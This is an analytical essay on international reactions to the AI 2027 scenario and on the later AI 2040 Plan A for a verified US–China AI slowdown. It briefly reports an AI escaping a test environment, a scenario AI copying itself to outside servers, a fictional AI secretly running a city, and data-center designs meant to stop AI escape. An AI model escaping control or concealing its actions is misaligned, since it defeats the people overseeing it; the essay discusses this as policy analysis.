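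In an essay on September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown and urged Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China. He warned that if China took the lead in AI, America and everyone else would be in "grave danger." Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune article reposted by ChinaTechNews.com.

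*China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) describes Guo's reply as aimed at the chip restrictions, so the reply does not show that China rejected a slowdown itself. Even a government that wanted both countries to slow down would have rejected a proposal that also aimed to hold China back. Beijing's view of a mutual slowdown will remain unknown until someone proposes one without the chip restrictions.

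### State newspapers look for a motive

Chinese state newspapers mostly responded to Anthropic by questioning its motives. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) replies directly to the *2028* scenarios. Its reporters argue that Anthropic published them to make itself look superior, weaken its competitors and sell more abroad. They mention that Anthropic had advertised for "geopolitical analysts" at up to $295,000 a year, and that its models cost dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's.

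But the reporters explicitly decline to judge the merits of its proposals, and they don't say whether Chinese companies depend on smuggled chips and copied answers.

The same month, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far. Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state newspaper Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder," meaning that it wanted to stop others from advancing the way it had. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba hadn't answered the newspaper's request for comment.

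A Global Times editorial called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back Chinese AI (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). The People's Daily website carried a Global Times article in which an expert called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless" (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). These pieces shouldn't count as separate opinions, because the People's Daily owns Global Times. Both are in English, so they are presumably meant for foreign readers.

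Tian, the Commerce Ministry and the reporters at Science and Technology Daily all used the word "anxiety" to describe the American mood. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with a Fudan University scholar, opens by describing American alarm as "close to panic." Chinese readers of such articles can take each new accusation of theft as proof that China is catching up. That belief is more comfortable than fear and gives them little reason to want a crash program.

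### A DeepSeek researcher loses patience

The angriest response came from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who makes models run faster on chips. On September 13, he wrote on his personal blog that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. He said Anthropic controlling AGI would be no less serious than Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Liu's post went viral. Huxiu and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. In the ChinaTalk article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) found overwhelming support for Liu on the sites where Chinese technologists gather. Some users called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human." DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

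Liu reasons much like the Americans he dislikes. He wants DeepSeek to keep up because he thinks Anthropic would misuse powerful AI, and Anthropic says democracies must lead because China would misuse it. He also expects AI to match his own skill within a year and regrets this, but he sees no point in stopping while other companies carry on. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. Liu faces a trust dilemma in his own career, although he is talking about companies rather than governments.

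Zhang thinks Chinese technologists' attitudes are hardening because they feel let down. They grew up with an international research community and assumed that their American colleagues wanted roughly what they did, but now they find that some of those colleagues believe they are fighting a new Cold War. At a conference in Seoul, she explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese man who has worked around AI for years. She told him that Amodei thinks democracy is better than dictatorship and AI will bring enormous power, so democracies must keep chips from China. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. She writes that political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a commercial motive or a coordinated plot, and so miss how sincere many Americans are.

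She is describing a viral post and the people who replied to it, not a representative sample. Still, any agreement would require these people to slow their work down and to believe that the other side was slowing down too.

### People in China who worry about AI

People in China who work on AI safety have a different complaint, that race talk weakens them at home. Samm Sacks heard this at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, when a Chinese participant complained about the opening line of the newly released AI Action Plan.

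Anyone who asks Chinese officials to restrain Chinese companies has to explain why China should accept limits when the White House has just announced that it wants to dominate. Americans who want limits face the same problem when Vance asks whether China will pause. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement."

The Shanghai remark is good evidence of how talk of a race can do harm, but it comes secondhand from one unnamed participant. That person was also talking about an official plan, and Chinese officials can ignore a scenario by a small American nonprofit much more easily than a White House document.

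Some Chinese experts seem to share the fears behind *AI 2027*. In June 2026, a WIRED reporter attended a conference in Zhongguancun, Beijing's high-tech district, with sessions on topics from humanoid robots to recursive self-improvement. The reporter's article was titled *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*. In April, two leading Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, had joined Senator Sanders for a panel on existential risk, and a widely republished Chinese commentary stressed Sanders's idea of a treaty like those of the Cold War, according to Duff.

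Chinese scientists' warnings about AI risks have mainly influenced opinion inside China, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* For Chinese people who follow AI casually, these scientists are among the most prominent authorities on what it might do to society. On this basis, the paper makes a good case that if the warnings were a psychological operation to persuade Americans to slow down, as skeptics sometimes suspect, it would be an incompetent one.

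Most of the Chinese public seems less worried. More than 85 percent of Chinese respondents expect AI to do more good than harm, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans, according to Stanford University figures quoted in Asterisk. The magazine warns that in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same from outside. People afraid of being left behind may rush to use AI and tell a pollster they welcome it.

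Senior officials have also begun to talk about AI safety. In June 2026, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister of China's planning commission, spoke of strengthening prevention and jointly defending against AI risks. In July, Xi told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain "under human control." Zhang, at ChinaTalk, sees signs of real concern, but her colleague Jordan Schneider suspects that the July speech, which also praised openness, was partly a performance for foreigners, like the one Xi gave at Davos in 2017.

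Chinese statements about AI safety are also hard to translate, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, warns Western researchers against seeing an "imagined convergence" in documents that use the word. Chinese standards for "AI safety" put politically sensitive content first, so a company that signs a safety pledge may be promising to keep its chatbot from criticizing the party. Xi's remark about human control is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

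### Hardening, indifference or shared worry?

Chinese reactions hardened during 2026, but *AI 2027* probably had little to do with it. In January, AI Era still wrote about Amodei with affection. Over the next eight months, Anthropic accused four of China's best-known AI companies of copying its models and asked Washington for tighter restrictions on China, and US agencies made accusations of their own. By September, Chinese technologists were applauding a comparison with Hitler. Their complaints are about real accusations and restrictions, which directly affect their companies.

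*AI 2027* drew some resentment about bias, much curiosity among people who follow technology, and apparently no official response. State newspapers answered *2028* within a month, so if *AI 2027* had alarmed the Chinese government, one would expect at least an angry editorial. But officials could have read it and kept quiet.

People in China who worry about AI are perhaps the most important group for anyone who wants an agreement, but Americans have so far offered them little they can use. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) does offer a plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence together. It came out on July 9, eight days before Xi's speech in Shanghai was in the news. Chinese officials and state media seem to have ignored the plan.

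Duff's picture is also too hopeful, given his own findings. Many of the Chinese readers who liked Amodei's January essay had read a version without the passages about their government, so their goodwill was partly a response to an incomplete text. In September, their own newspapers reported what he thought of a Chinese lead.

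## What do readers outside the United States and China object to?

In *AI 2027*, Americans, Chinese officials and AIs make nearly all the important decisions. America's allies are "out of the loop." European and other governments demand a pause, but an American committee decides. Taiwan matters because it makes chips and the American and Chinese militaries might fight over it. The United Nations lends its name to a world government that Washington controls.

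Readers outside the two countries can think the story is fair to China and still object that a plot with two players hides the choices other governments have. An official in Brussels or Taipei who believes the plot may conclude that their only option is to pick a side.

The writers could answer that they are forecasting, and that allies will probably be left out. Events in 2026 give them some support. The American order of June 2026 would have barred even Britain's AI Security Institute from models it had helped test, and Trump and Xi made their AI dialogue bilateral.

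But the story's own numbers make the omission harder to justify. The American and Chinese shares of the world's computing power in August 2027 leave about 20 percent for everyone else, twice what China has. These chips are presumably scattered across many countries, so no single project could use them all. Other governments could still try to pool them, but nobody in the story considers this.

### Ten endings from Brussels

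*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes five futures with two endings each and gives Europe a larger part. It came out in July, three months after *AI 2027*, but the team had started work the previous August, so it isn't simply a reply. It also isn't an independent check on *AI 2027*, because the team used that scenario's estimates of future computing power, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts who commented on drafts. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the US–China race is largely a fiction, also commented as one of the 20.

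The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that might shape AI and kept the nine that seemed most relevant to policy and most independent of each other. It treated each of the nine as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations, and threw out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race in which AI could not greatly speed up AI research, because it doubted that governments would then make AI a security priority. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, which it revised after hearing from the experts.

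Rivalry and cooperation are both among the nine factors. Rivalry means both governments have launched big projects, costing over $10 billion for instance, to beat the other to a decisive strategic advantage. Cooperation means a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union. A deal between Washington and Beijing alone wouldn't count, because the European Union must also take part.

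Theft didn't make the list. The team treated poor security at AI companies as a cause of other things, such as China catching up quickly, and it did the same with a Chinese move against Taiwan. As a result, theft by a state is important in only one of the five futures:

| Future | Theft by a state | US–China rivalry | Cooperation | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | None | Fades as AI progress stalls | Voluntary rules on biological risks | Nearly catches up |
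| Big AI | None | China falls behind for lack of chips | Little | Depends on American companies |
| Diplomacy | One failed attempt | Continues during talks | A treaty in one ending | Pays for safety research |
| Arms Race | China steals American weights | Drives the plot | A truce in one ending | Inspects both sides in one ending |
| Take-off | None | Governments back their leading companies | Mostly on biological risks | Moves closer to China |

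### The theft as Europe might see it

The theft in the Arms Race future closely resembles the one in *AI 2027*, including the year, the insider and the spies' decision to wait for a better model.

The main difference is that China mobilizes first in *AI 2027*, while the United States does in the Brussels version. There, the American president fears that China might pull ahead, so he secretly brings the three leading American companies into a government project. China finds out and responds with its own national project. This is much closer to what critics of race talk expect, because the president's fear helps create the rival he was afraid of.

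The theft also achieves less. China has trouble running the stolen models efficiently on its own chips. It keeps them out of its military systems because it suspects someone has tampered with their training data. Within about a year of the theft, it is falling behind again.

Özcan and colleagues' scenario is strongest on how the theft harms an ally. Washington keeps the theft secret. A month later, it forbids European companies to sell China chipmaking equipment or spare parts, without warning the EU. European spies have meanwhile discovered the secret American project, and the president of the European Commission hints at it in an angry speech. The United States threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe, and European leaders tone down their statements. A plot with only two countries can't include this kind of harm to allies who were never told about the theft, although it seems a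 likely result of a real one.

In July 2028, China's president proposes that both countries pause military AI, and links the offer to what China will do about Taiwan. A few European states partly support him, and Britain and India try to arrange talks. The United States refuses because it can't verify a pause. In one ending, China then invades Taiwan. In the other, it blockades the island and threatens nuclear war, and the two powers agree to a truce that neither can verify.

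The truce gives Europe its biggest role in any of the ten endings. The EU and several neutral countries place auditors in data centers and chip factories, and each new crisis increases their authority. Eventually, the EU argues that it can't monitor AI it doesn't understand. The two powers then let it develop advanced AI under their joint supervision, which makes it the third AI power.

Outside inspectors are a good answer to a problem in *AI 2027*, where talks stall because neither side trusts the other's tests. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the answer is incomplete. They ask whether someone could coerce the auditors, and whether more efficient training might allow dangerous work in small underground data centers. I would add that the EU has a conflict of interest, since it ends up building what it inspects.

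The Brussels version also has omissions. Nobody in Taipei makes a decision in either ending of the Arms Race, even when Chinese troops land and the island's chip factories blow up. India gets about a sentence. Poorer countries mostly receive things, such as a share of an AI tax under the treaty in the Diplomacy future.

### A theft that doesn't start a race

The scenario with that treaty also includes the only other attempt by a state to steal weights. An American AI called Nova has escaped its company's control and copied itself to rented servers, which frightens governments into cooperating. By 2031, the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries have agreed to license advanced AI. Licensed companies accept inspections and pay a 25 percent tax, which the member countries share according to population and need.

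A country outside the treaty then tries to steal a licensed company's weights. It fails, but investigators discover that it has blackmailed two researchers into revealing important algorithms. The members suspend new licenses for a while and tighten security. The EU wants to move the models into secure public data centers and let companies use them only remotely. Other members and the companies say this would slow growth too much.

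In this scenario, countries argue about security after a theft but keep cooperating. So a writer can take spying seriously without making it the start of a race. However, the thief is a minor outsider and the treaty already exists. A theft by China before any treaty would be a much harder test of that approach.

### Planning for several futures

Özcan and colleagues give no probabilities for their futures. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, they chose these futures partly to provoke thought, so that officials could test policies against a range of possibilities. The think tank has since looked for policies that would work in all of them, and its *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* contains twenty. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report with RAND's European branch, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) call for a European preparedness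 plan. *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, a page on the charitable funding site Manifund, mentions workshops and private briefings as ways to bring the scenarios to EU officials.

Other governments have also considered several possible futures. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes a British exercise in which geopolitics is one uncertainty alongside AI's abilities, safety and adoption, and who has access to it. In Canada, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet hosted a similar exercise with the think tank CIGI, which published it as *AI National Security Scenarios*. Neither exercise seems to have been prompted by *AI 2027*.

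Planning for several futures makes sense for a country that can't choose which one it gets, but nobody can say how seriously to take each one. A finance minister will want to know whether the arms race deserves most of the budget or almost none of it, and a policy that does fairly well in every future may do too little in the worst. *AI 2027* at least describes a single path, so readers can check it against events.

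### Join, hedge or refuse

A US–China race can affect a small country even if people there don't believe in it. Students in an AI governance course at Aalborg University in Denmark read Aschenbrenner's case for an American victory and consider what Denmark should do. The course page describes his essay as one of the most hawkish mainstream views. It pairs the essay with the opposite argument, that AI is a normal technology, and includes questions about the risks of both accepting and rejecting the race framing.

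The students can accept the contest and propose closer cooperation with NATO, or data centers in Denmark for its allies. They can reject the framing and argue for international cooperation, or look for a balance between the American alliance and European independence. They can also ask what Denmark learned from living between great powers during the Cold War. These are exercises, so they don't show what Danes think, but the options are real, and *AI 2027* explores none of them.

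Özcan and colleagues imagine less comfortable kinds of hedging. In the Take-off future, Europe gives up on having a leading AI company of its own and relies heavily on free Chinese models, while its relations with Washington worsen. In Big AI, it stays with American suppliers, which in one ending threaten to leave unless the EU weakens its data protection rules. Europe avoids the race in both futures but becomes dependent on foreign AI.

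### A Taiwanese reader

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and now its ambassador for cyberspace governance, introduced *AI 2027* to readers of Business Weekly Taiwan in a column on April 24, 2025. She described Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster and relayed his warning that AI could slip out of human control by 2030 if governments and companies race only to beat their competitors. Trump had just announced sweeping tariffs, and she feared that governments would use money needed for AI safety to rescue the companies hurt by them. She also wanted small, reliable models for particular purposes.

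Tang mentioned neither the stolen weights nor the danger to Taiwan. Many Chinese writers also left out the theft that month, and some people suspected self-censorship. But Tang left it out even though Taiwan has a free press, perhaps because she thought losing control of AI was the more important part of the story. Her column is a small reason to be cautious about attributing the Chinese omissions to self-censorship.

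Tang has been more critical since. She contrasted the "dominating view of AI 2027" with her own hope that people and AI will become a superintelligence together. She rejects the idea that one system or country has to win, but she doesn't dismiss the danger of a race. On the podcast Doom Debates (Shapira and Tang 2026), she put the risk of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity by 2100 at roughly 50 percent and said that a race for AI supremacy could be one of the triggers.

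Tang also called belief in AI doom self-fulfilling, because people who feel doomed stop trying to improve matters. Shapira replied that fear could just as well make people fight back, and she agreed that some fear is useful. Her argument applies quite well to countries that *AI 2027* leaves out, because race stories could make officials in a small country give up, in addition to the usual worry that they make governments too aggressive.

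Shapira's stronger objection was that an island can't protect itself from a nuclear war or a struggle between superintelligences, however well it governs itself. Tang answered that local defenses can improve along with AI, citing a Taiwanese system that finds fraudulent advertisements and has them taken down automatically. That system is impressive, but stopping an invasion would be much harder.

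Taiwan's best protection may be its place in the supply chain. Tang says the chips are Taiwanese whether they run in Arizona or the United Arab Emirates, although Taiwan itself prefers small specialized models to giant ones. Taiwan's role could matter a great deal for a US–China agreement, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and many of those factories are in Taiwan. Taiwan would have to help enforce the agreement, but China, which claims the island, might not let Taiwan sign it.

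Tang's own story, *Transparent Horse*, looks back from 2040 on a world that refused to give AI important powers unless people could inspect its reasoning, overrule it and shut it down. This restraint nearly fails three times. In the worst case, an AI secretly running a city neglects three poor districts, and 17 people die in the riots that follow. Countries enforce the rules through inspections modeled on those for nuclear weapons, and insurers punish companies that hide things. In 2037, experts in Lagos, Helsinki and Bogotá use a shared AI system to find a workable response to a West African water crisis in six hours.

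The story gives roles to many of the people missing from *AI 2027*, though it isn't a direct reply to it. Tang admits that competitors cheat and that the rules barely hold. But she never names the United States or China, so readers don't learn why either would let inspectors in.

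## Does the authors' later plan for a US–China deal answer the objection?

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project tries to explain why the United States and China would let each other's inspectors in. It came out in July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027*, and also tells its story year by year, but Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the companies had carried on as before, and the two governments delay it until 2040.

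Parts of the plan are still predictions. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the writers decided America would make only good choices. Other countries act as they plausibly would, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves their interests. Kokotajlo thinks that telling a plan as a story exposes weaknesses that are easy to miss in a policy paper. The team admits that the story format also makes it hard to tell advice from forecast.

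### Why the two governments agree

In the story, Congress passes a mild transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. The candidates argue about five options, which Kokotajlo described on Lawfare's podcast in August 2026:

| Option | What the US government does |
|---|---|
| Plan D | Lets American companies race as fast as they can |
| Plan C | Slows them by a few months for safety, but keeps them ahead of China |
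| Plan B | Slows them and also holds China back, through export controls, cyberattacks or even military strikes |
| Plan A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly under mutual inspection |
| Plan S | Makes a deal to stop development altogether |

Aschenbrenner's proposals are roughly Plan C, and Gladstone's are closer to Plan B.

The new president chooses Plan A in 2029. Several alarming models have convinced Washington that it is losing control of events, but analysts insist that China will pull ahead if America slows down alone. So the president proposes that both countries slow down. China's leaders have similar fears about AI, and because they are losing the race, an enforced tie would benefit them. America is also winning in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but there it refuses China's offer.

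### What they agree to do

The two governments don't trust each other, so they start by counting chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Both governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centers that use a whole power plant's output. The team estimates that the governments would find 98.5 percent of the chips. Those chips then go to licensed sites that the other country can inspect. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars.

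Some licensed sites only run finished models for customers, and what customers type stays as private as it is today. Slow connections between the chips make these sites very inefficient for training. Companies train new models and do AI research at the other sites, where they have to publish nearly everything, including their algorithms and training methods but not the weights. The team calls this total research transparency. Anyone could then check whether a company was taking dangerous risks or secretly training its AI to favor someone. Companies that are behind could also catch up, so no single company or country would control the best AI.

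The deal's central rule bans intelligence explosions, in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself faster and faster. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable new AI may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that is about as good as the best human experts, keep it in closely guarded data centers, and use it to work on alignment. This is slower than an intelligence explosion, but the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs.

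The team doubts that a deal would last, so it doesn't recommend stopping for good. Alexander mentions the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until someone could train a dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. The pause can continue past 2040 if alignment remains unsolved.

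### What happens if someone cheats

In one branch of the story, China hides some of its chips and secretly works on superintelligence. According to the AI Futures Project, the secret effort has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world had the equivalent of 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and about half of that computing power was used for AI research.

Kokotajlo guesses that ten times more computing power makes AI research about three times faster. The secret project has 1/200 of the computing power the world was using for research, so by this rule it would need about 12 years to do what the world did in one. The comparison is rough because in a real race several companies would divide those 100 million chips among themselves. But it shows why the team thinks a cheater would need more than a decade, and why the team wants to finish the work on alignment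 within about that time.

An open breakdown of the deal would be more dangerous. Both countries keep building data centers during the slowdown, so they might have 100 times as much computing power as when it began. If they started racing again, they would progress about ten times faster by Kokotajlo's rule, so a final stretch that would once have taken a year would take about five weeks.

The team therefore wants each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centers with built-in kill switches. In case someone disables the switches, China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia. Each country could easily seize the other's data centers near its border, so the owner would probably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes this would return both countries to where they were before the deal, without a war.

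### What is left to steal

Publishing the research would remove one of the main reasons for spying. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep American algorithms secret, but under Plan A Chinese researchers could read them. Companies would have less reason to invest in better algorithms if competitors could copy them immediately. The team welcomes this because governments can count and destroy chips but can't take back a published algorithm. Romeo Dean, one of the writers, has conceded that regulators would still have to bring about most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

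The weights would still be worth stealing, perhaps more than they are now. On the story's default path, AI goes from matching top human experts to superintelligence in only two months. A secret project that stole the expert-level AI could skip most of the research, although with so few chips it would need more than two months to reach superintelligence. Under Plan A, the data centers' connections to the outside are so slow that copying the weights would take decades, compared with two hours in *AI 2027*, and guards search people for USB drives. These measures are mainly meant to stop the AI from escaping, but they would also stop thieves.

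The story probably still includes Chinese spies. In the announcement thread, one reader asked whether anyone other than China's Ministry of State Security might steal the weights, which suggests that the ministry steals them in the story. Kokotajlo doesn't expect spying to prevent cooperation. He compares the relationship he wants to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials planned the war together while Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project.

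The deal treats American and Chinese cheating alike. China can inspect American data centers and would know where nearly all American chips are. The story is less balanced, because China runs a secret project in one branch, while the writers have ruled out bad American choices from the start. Readers who already thought *AI 2027* was unfair to China will notice this. A branch in which Chinese inspectors catch an American company cheating would test the deal just as well, and perhaps better, because America would have more to lose by sharing its research.

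Some people who like the openness doubt that it is practical. In the post *total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, which tests AI models, describes a more limited system in which outside auditors examine the companies' work. The staff member thinks this could achieve a lot, but that anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether an AI can be trusted. Thomas Larsen, another of the plan's writers, has said that the deal could work with less openness.

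### Would both countries sign?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of AI doesn't mean the US and China can agree on terms. Beijing would like Plan A because it would get American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would refuse for the same reasons. If the deal instead kept America well ahead, China would see it as containment. Inspectors can check whether a country is complying with a deal, but they can't make compliance worthwhile for it.

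The plan's writers have conceded part of this, agreeing in reply to another critic that a country that is behind generally wants a deal more than one that is ahead. If China caught up, America would have more reason to sign but China would have less, so there may never be a time when both are eager.

The best answer to Friedman is that whoever leads the race is also in danger. Kokotajlo thinks AI developed under current conditions would probably turn on the people who built it. He also fears that a company or president in sole control of superintelligence could end American democracy. An official who believes this would give up little by sharing algorithms with China. Friedman's objection is much stronger for officials who think America can win safely, as Vance seems to.

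Friedman also objects to how the writers explain China's agreement. They say that the Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate the importance of superintelligence but will once the stakes are clear. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. This is a good objection, and it also applies to *AI 2027*, because in both stories China's leaders come to see AI much as the writers do. That view leads to nationalization and theft in *AI 2027* and to a deal in *AI 2040*.

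Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who used to work for the British government, called the plan "deeply naive" about politics. He thinks it would turn a race between companies into a more dangerous race between governments, and he compares its controls on chips and research to central planning. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team argued that governments would handle a race better if they already had ways to slow down together. It also denied proposing a central planner, saying that each country would regulate its own companies and that the public could see the evidence behind each ban. On China, it repeated that the status quo is terrible for Beijing and that Chinese leaders will "wake up to this reality."

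Two days later, the team decided its reply had been too combative. It softened the tone and withdrew two of its accusations that Krier had misrepresented the plan, but stood by its views.

Krier had also asked what would happen to Taiwan, and the team didn't mention it when answering his points about China. This is a serious gap, because the deal depends on controlling chip factories, many of which are in Taiwan. Kokotajlo gives a conflict over the island as an example of what could break the deal. Friedman adds that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have bargaining power. According to Alexander, other countries get a share of the benefits and a role short of a real vote, which he calls a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary.

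### Who settles the arguments?

The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether the two countries have agreed on enough for a deal. They have agreed to watch each other and to make their data centers easy to destroy, but they haven't agreed on how to decide which research is too dangerous. In one scene, the American president wants to ban a training method and Xi doesn't. "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other," Kokotajlo and colleagues write, and Xi gives in on condition that America accepts the same ban. In general, a method gets banned if most nations consider it unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its "bargaining clout."

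The critic thinks governments would want better rules before giving a rival the power to wreck their economy. Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but nothing gives such a clear warning that AI research has become dangerous, so experts would disagree about whether it had. A country might also destroy the data centers for another reason, such as its own economy depending on them less. Friedman fears that in a crisis each side would rush to act before it lost the chance.

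The team replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. It said even a loose arrangement would be a big improvement over the status quo. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a cautious government would sign. The two countries would probably need a court, or at least a fixed procedure and a waiting period, before either could use its kill switches.

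Other readers were more worried about their own governments. Many said tracking AI chips would create a "global panopticon." Alexander disputed this in a separate Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

### Does the plan still depend on a race?

Some readers think the plan repeats the main fault of *AI 2027*. One commented on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues that most politicians regard AI and China as separate subjects, but that the story requires them to see AI development as "inseparable from the competition with China," because otherwise they would have no reason to approach Beijing about it. The reader thought a president facing angry voters might take over the AI companies instead.

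Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the plan, also challenged the race framing. Larsen answered that people in Washington already think this way. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, dislikes the framing too, but thinks readers would dismiss the plan as unrealistic without it. Another critic he quotes complains instead that the plan doesn't take American hostility to China seriously enough.

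The group's clearest public admission that its critics may have a point came when Kokotajlo discussed Ngo's criticism on Lawfare's podcast. He said Ngo thinks the group is "inadvertently reinforcing this harmful narrative about the race with China." Ngo would rather tell policymakers that there is nothing to win, because the winner would lose control of its AI. Kokotajlo said the group talks about the race to start from how policymakers already think, but "maybe he's right about that."

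The five options show what Ngo means, because each is defined by what America does about China. Kokotajlo pointed out on the podcast that America could also restrain itself and hope China would follow, but this isn't among the options. He also regrets that nothing important happens in the story until the two countries make their deal. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Americans want regulation anyway and China would be more likely to join something that already existed.

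Rodriguez and Cox report another reason for this change. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. If he is right, a pause by America alone is less dangerous than in *AI 2027*, where DeepCent soon catches up. His belief and that scenario could both be true, since a company that copies others may not slow down until it has caught up.

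Domestic rules might also come sooner, which matters if Kokotajlo's own forecast is right. His median estimate is that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2028. In *AI 2040*, the president doesn't choose Plan A until 2029, because the story follows Larsen's somewhat later forecast.

### The chances of adoption

The writers don't expect their advice to prevail. Rodriguez and Cox report the writers' estimates of the chance of something like Plan A as 5 to 20 percent, while Friedman reports 3 to 15 percent. Kokotajlo's estimate rose from 15 to 18 percent within a month of publication, according to the host of the Lawfare podcast. His estimate for Plan D, the unrestrained race, fell from 30 to 20 percent.

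The host attributed the change to a July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an AI broke out of its test environment. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 AI company employees who wanted the government to be able to slow AI down and coordinate this with other countries. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. But he shifted most of the probability from Plan D to options other than Plan A, so he had become more hopeful about a slowdown in general than about a deal with China.

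Even if the plan were adopted, the writers estimate a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent and compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone." He still thinks every alternative is worse.

### Who has read it?

Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, but the AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have published a readership figure for *AI 2040*. The plan got some attention in Washington's trade press, where Axios' *First look* covered it the day it came out and told readers that the group wanted a "verified slowdown." Fans have made a comic and an unofficial visual novel of it. But the plan is long and has more than a dozen supplements, and the writers chose not to include a summary. A reader in the EA Forum's *ai 2040 plan a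 thread* doubted that something so strange would persuade policymakers.

Zvi expects most people to know the plan only as a few sentences, beginning with the advice to slow AI down and make a deal with China. Even so, that message is much more cooperative than what someone would take from a short summary of *AI 2027*, in which Chinese spies steal America's best model. The people who most need to hear it are those who read *AI 2027* but not the second story. There is no public sign that Vance has read the second one.

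### Which of the four claims does it answer?

*AI 2040* answers the claim that the group prefers hawkish policy to cooperation. The writers considered an option called "fight China" and recommended a deal instead. Their list of smaller policies is also neutral on chip controls, which they say the government should either enforce or repeal. But the plan can't change how people used *AI 2027* in the fifteen months before the plan appeared.

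*AI 2040* also begins with a race, so the claim that these stories presume rivalry still stands. The writers would say they are describing the world as it is. That depends on whether they are right about China, which a recommendation can't settle. The plan requires only that China will come to fear losing, which is easier to believe than that it is already racing to superintelligence.

The plan partly answers the claim that telling the story makes a race more likely. In a trust dilemma, inspections and kill switches reduce how much each government must trust the other in order to hold back, because a government that catches cheating early loses less by having held back. A story about Chinese spies would then do less harm, since the deal already assumes that both sides will try to cheat. But this depends on the monitoring technology working, and Friedman points out that, by the project's own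 assessment, core parts of it are behind schedule or not yet started.
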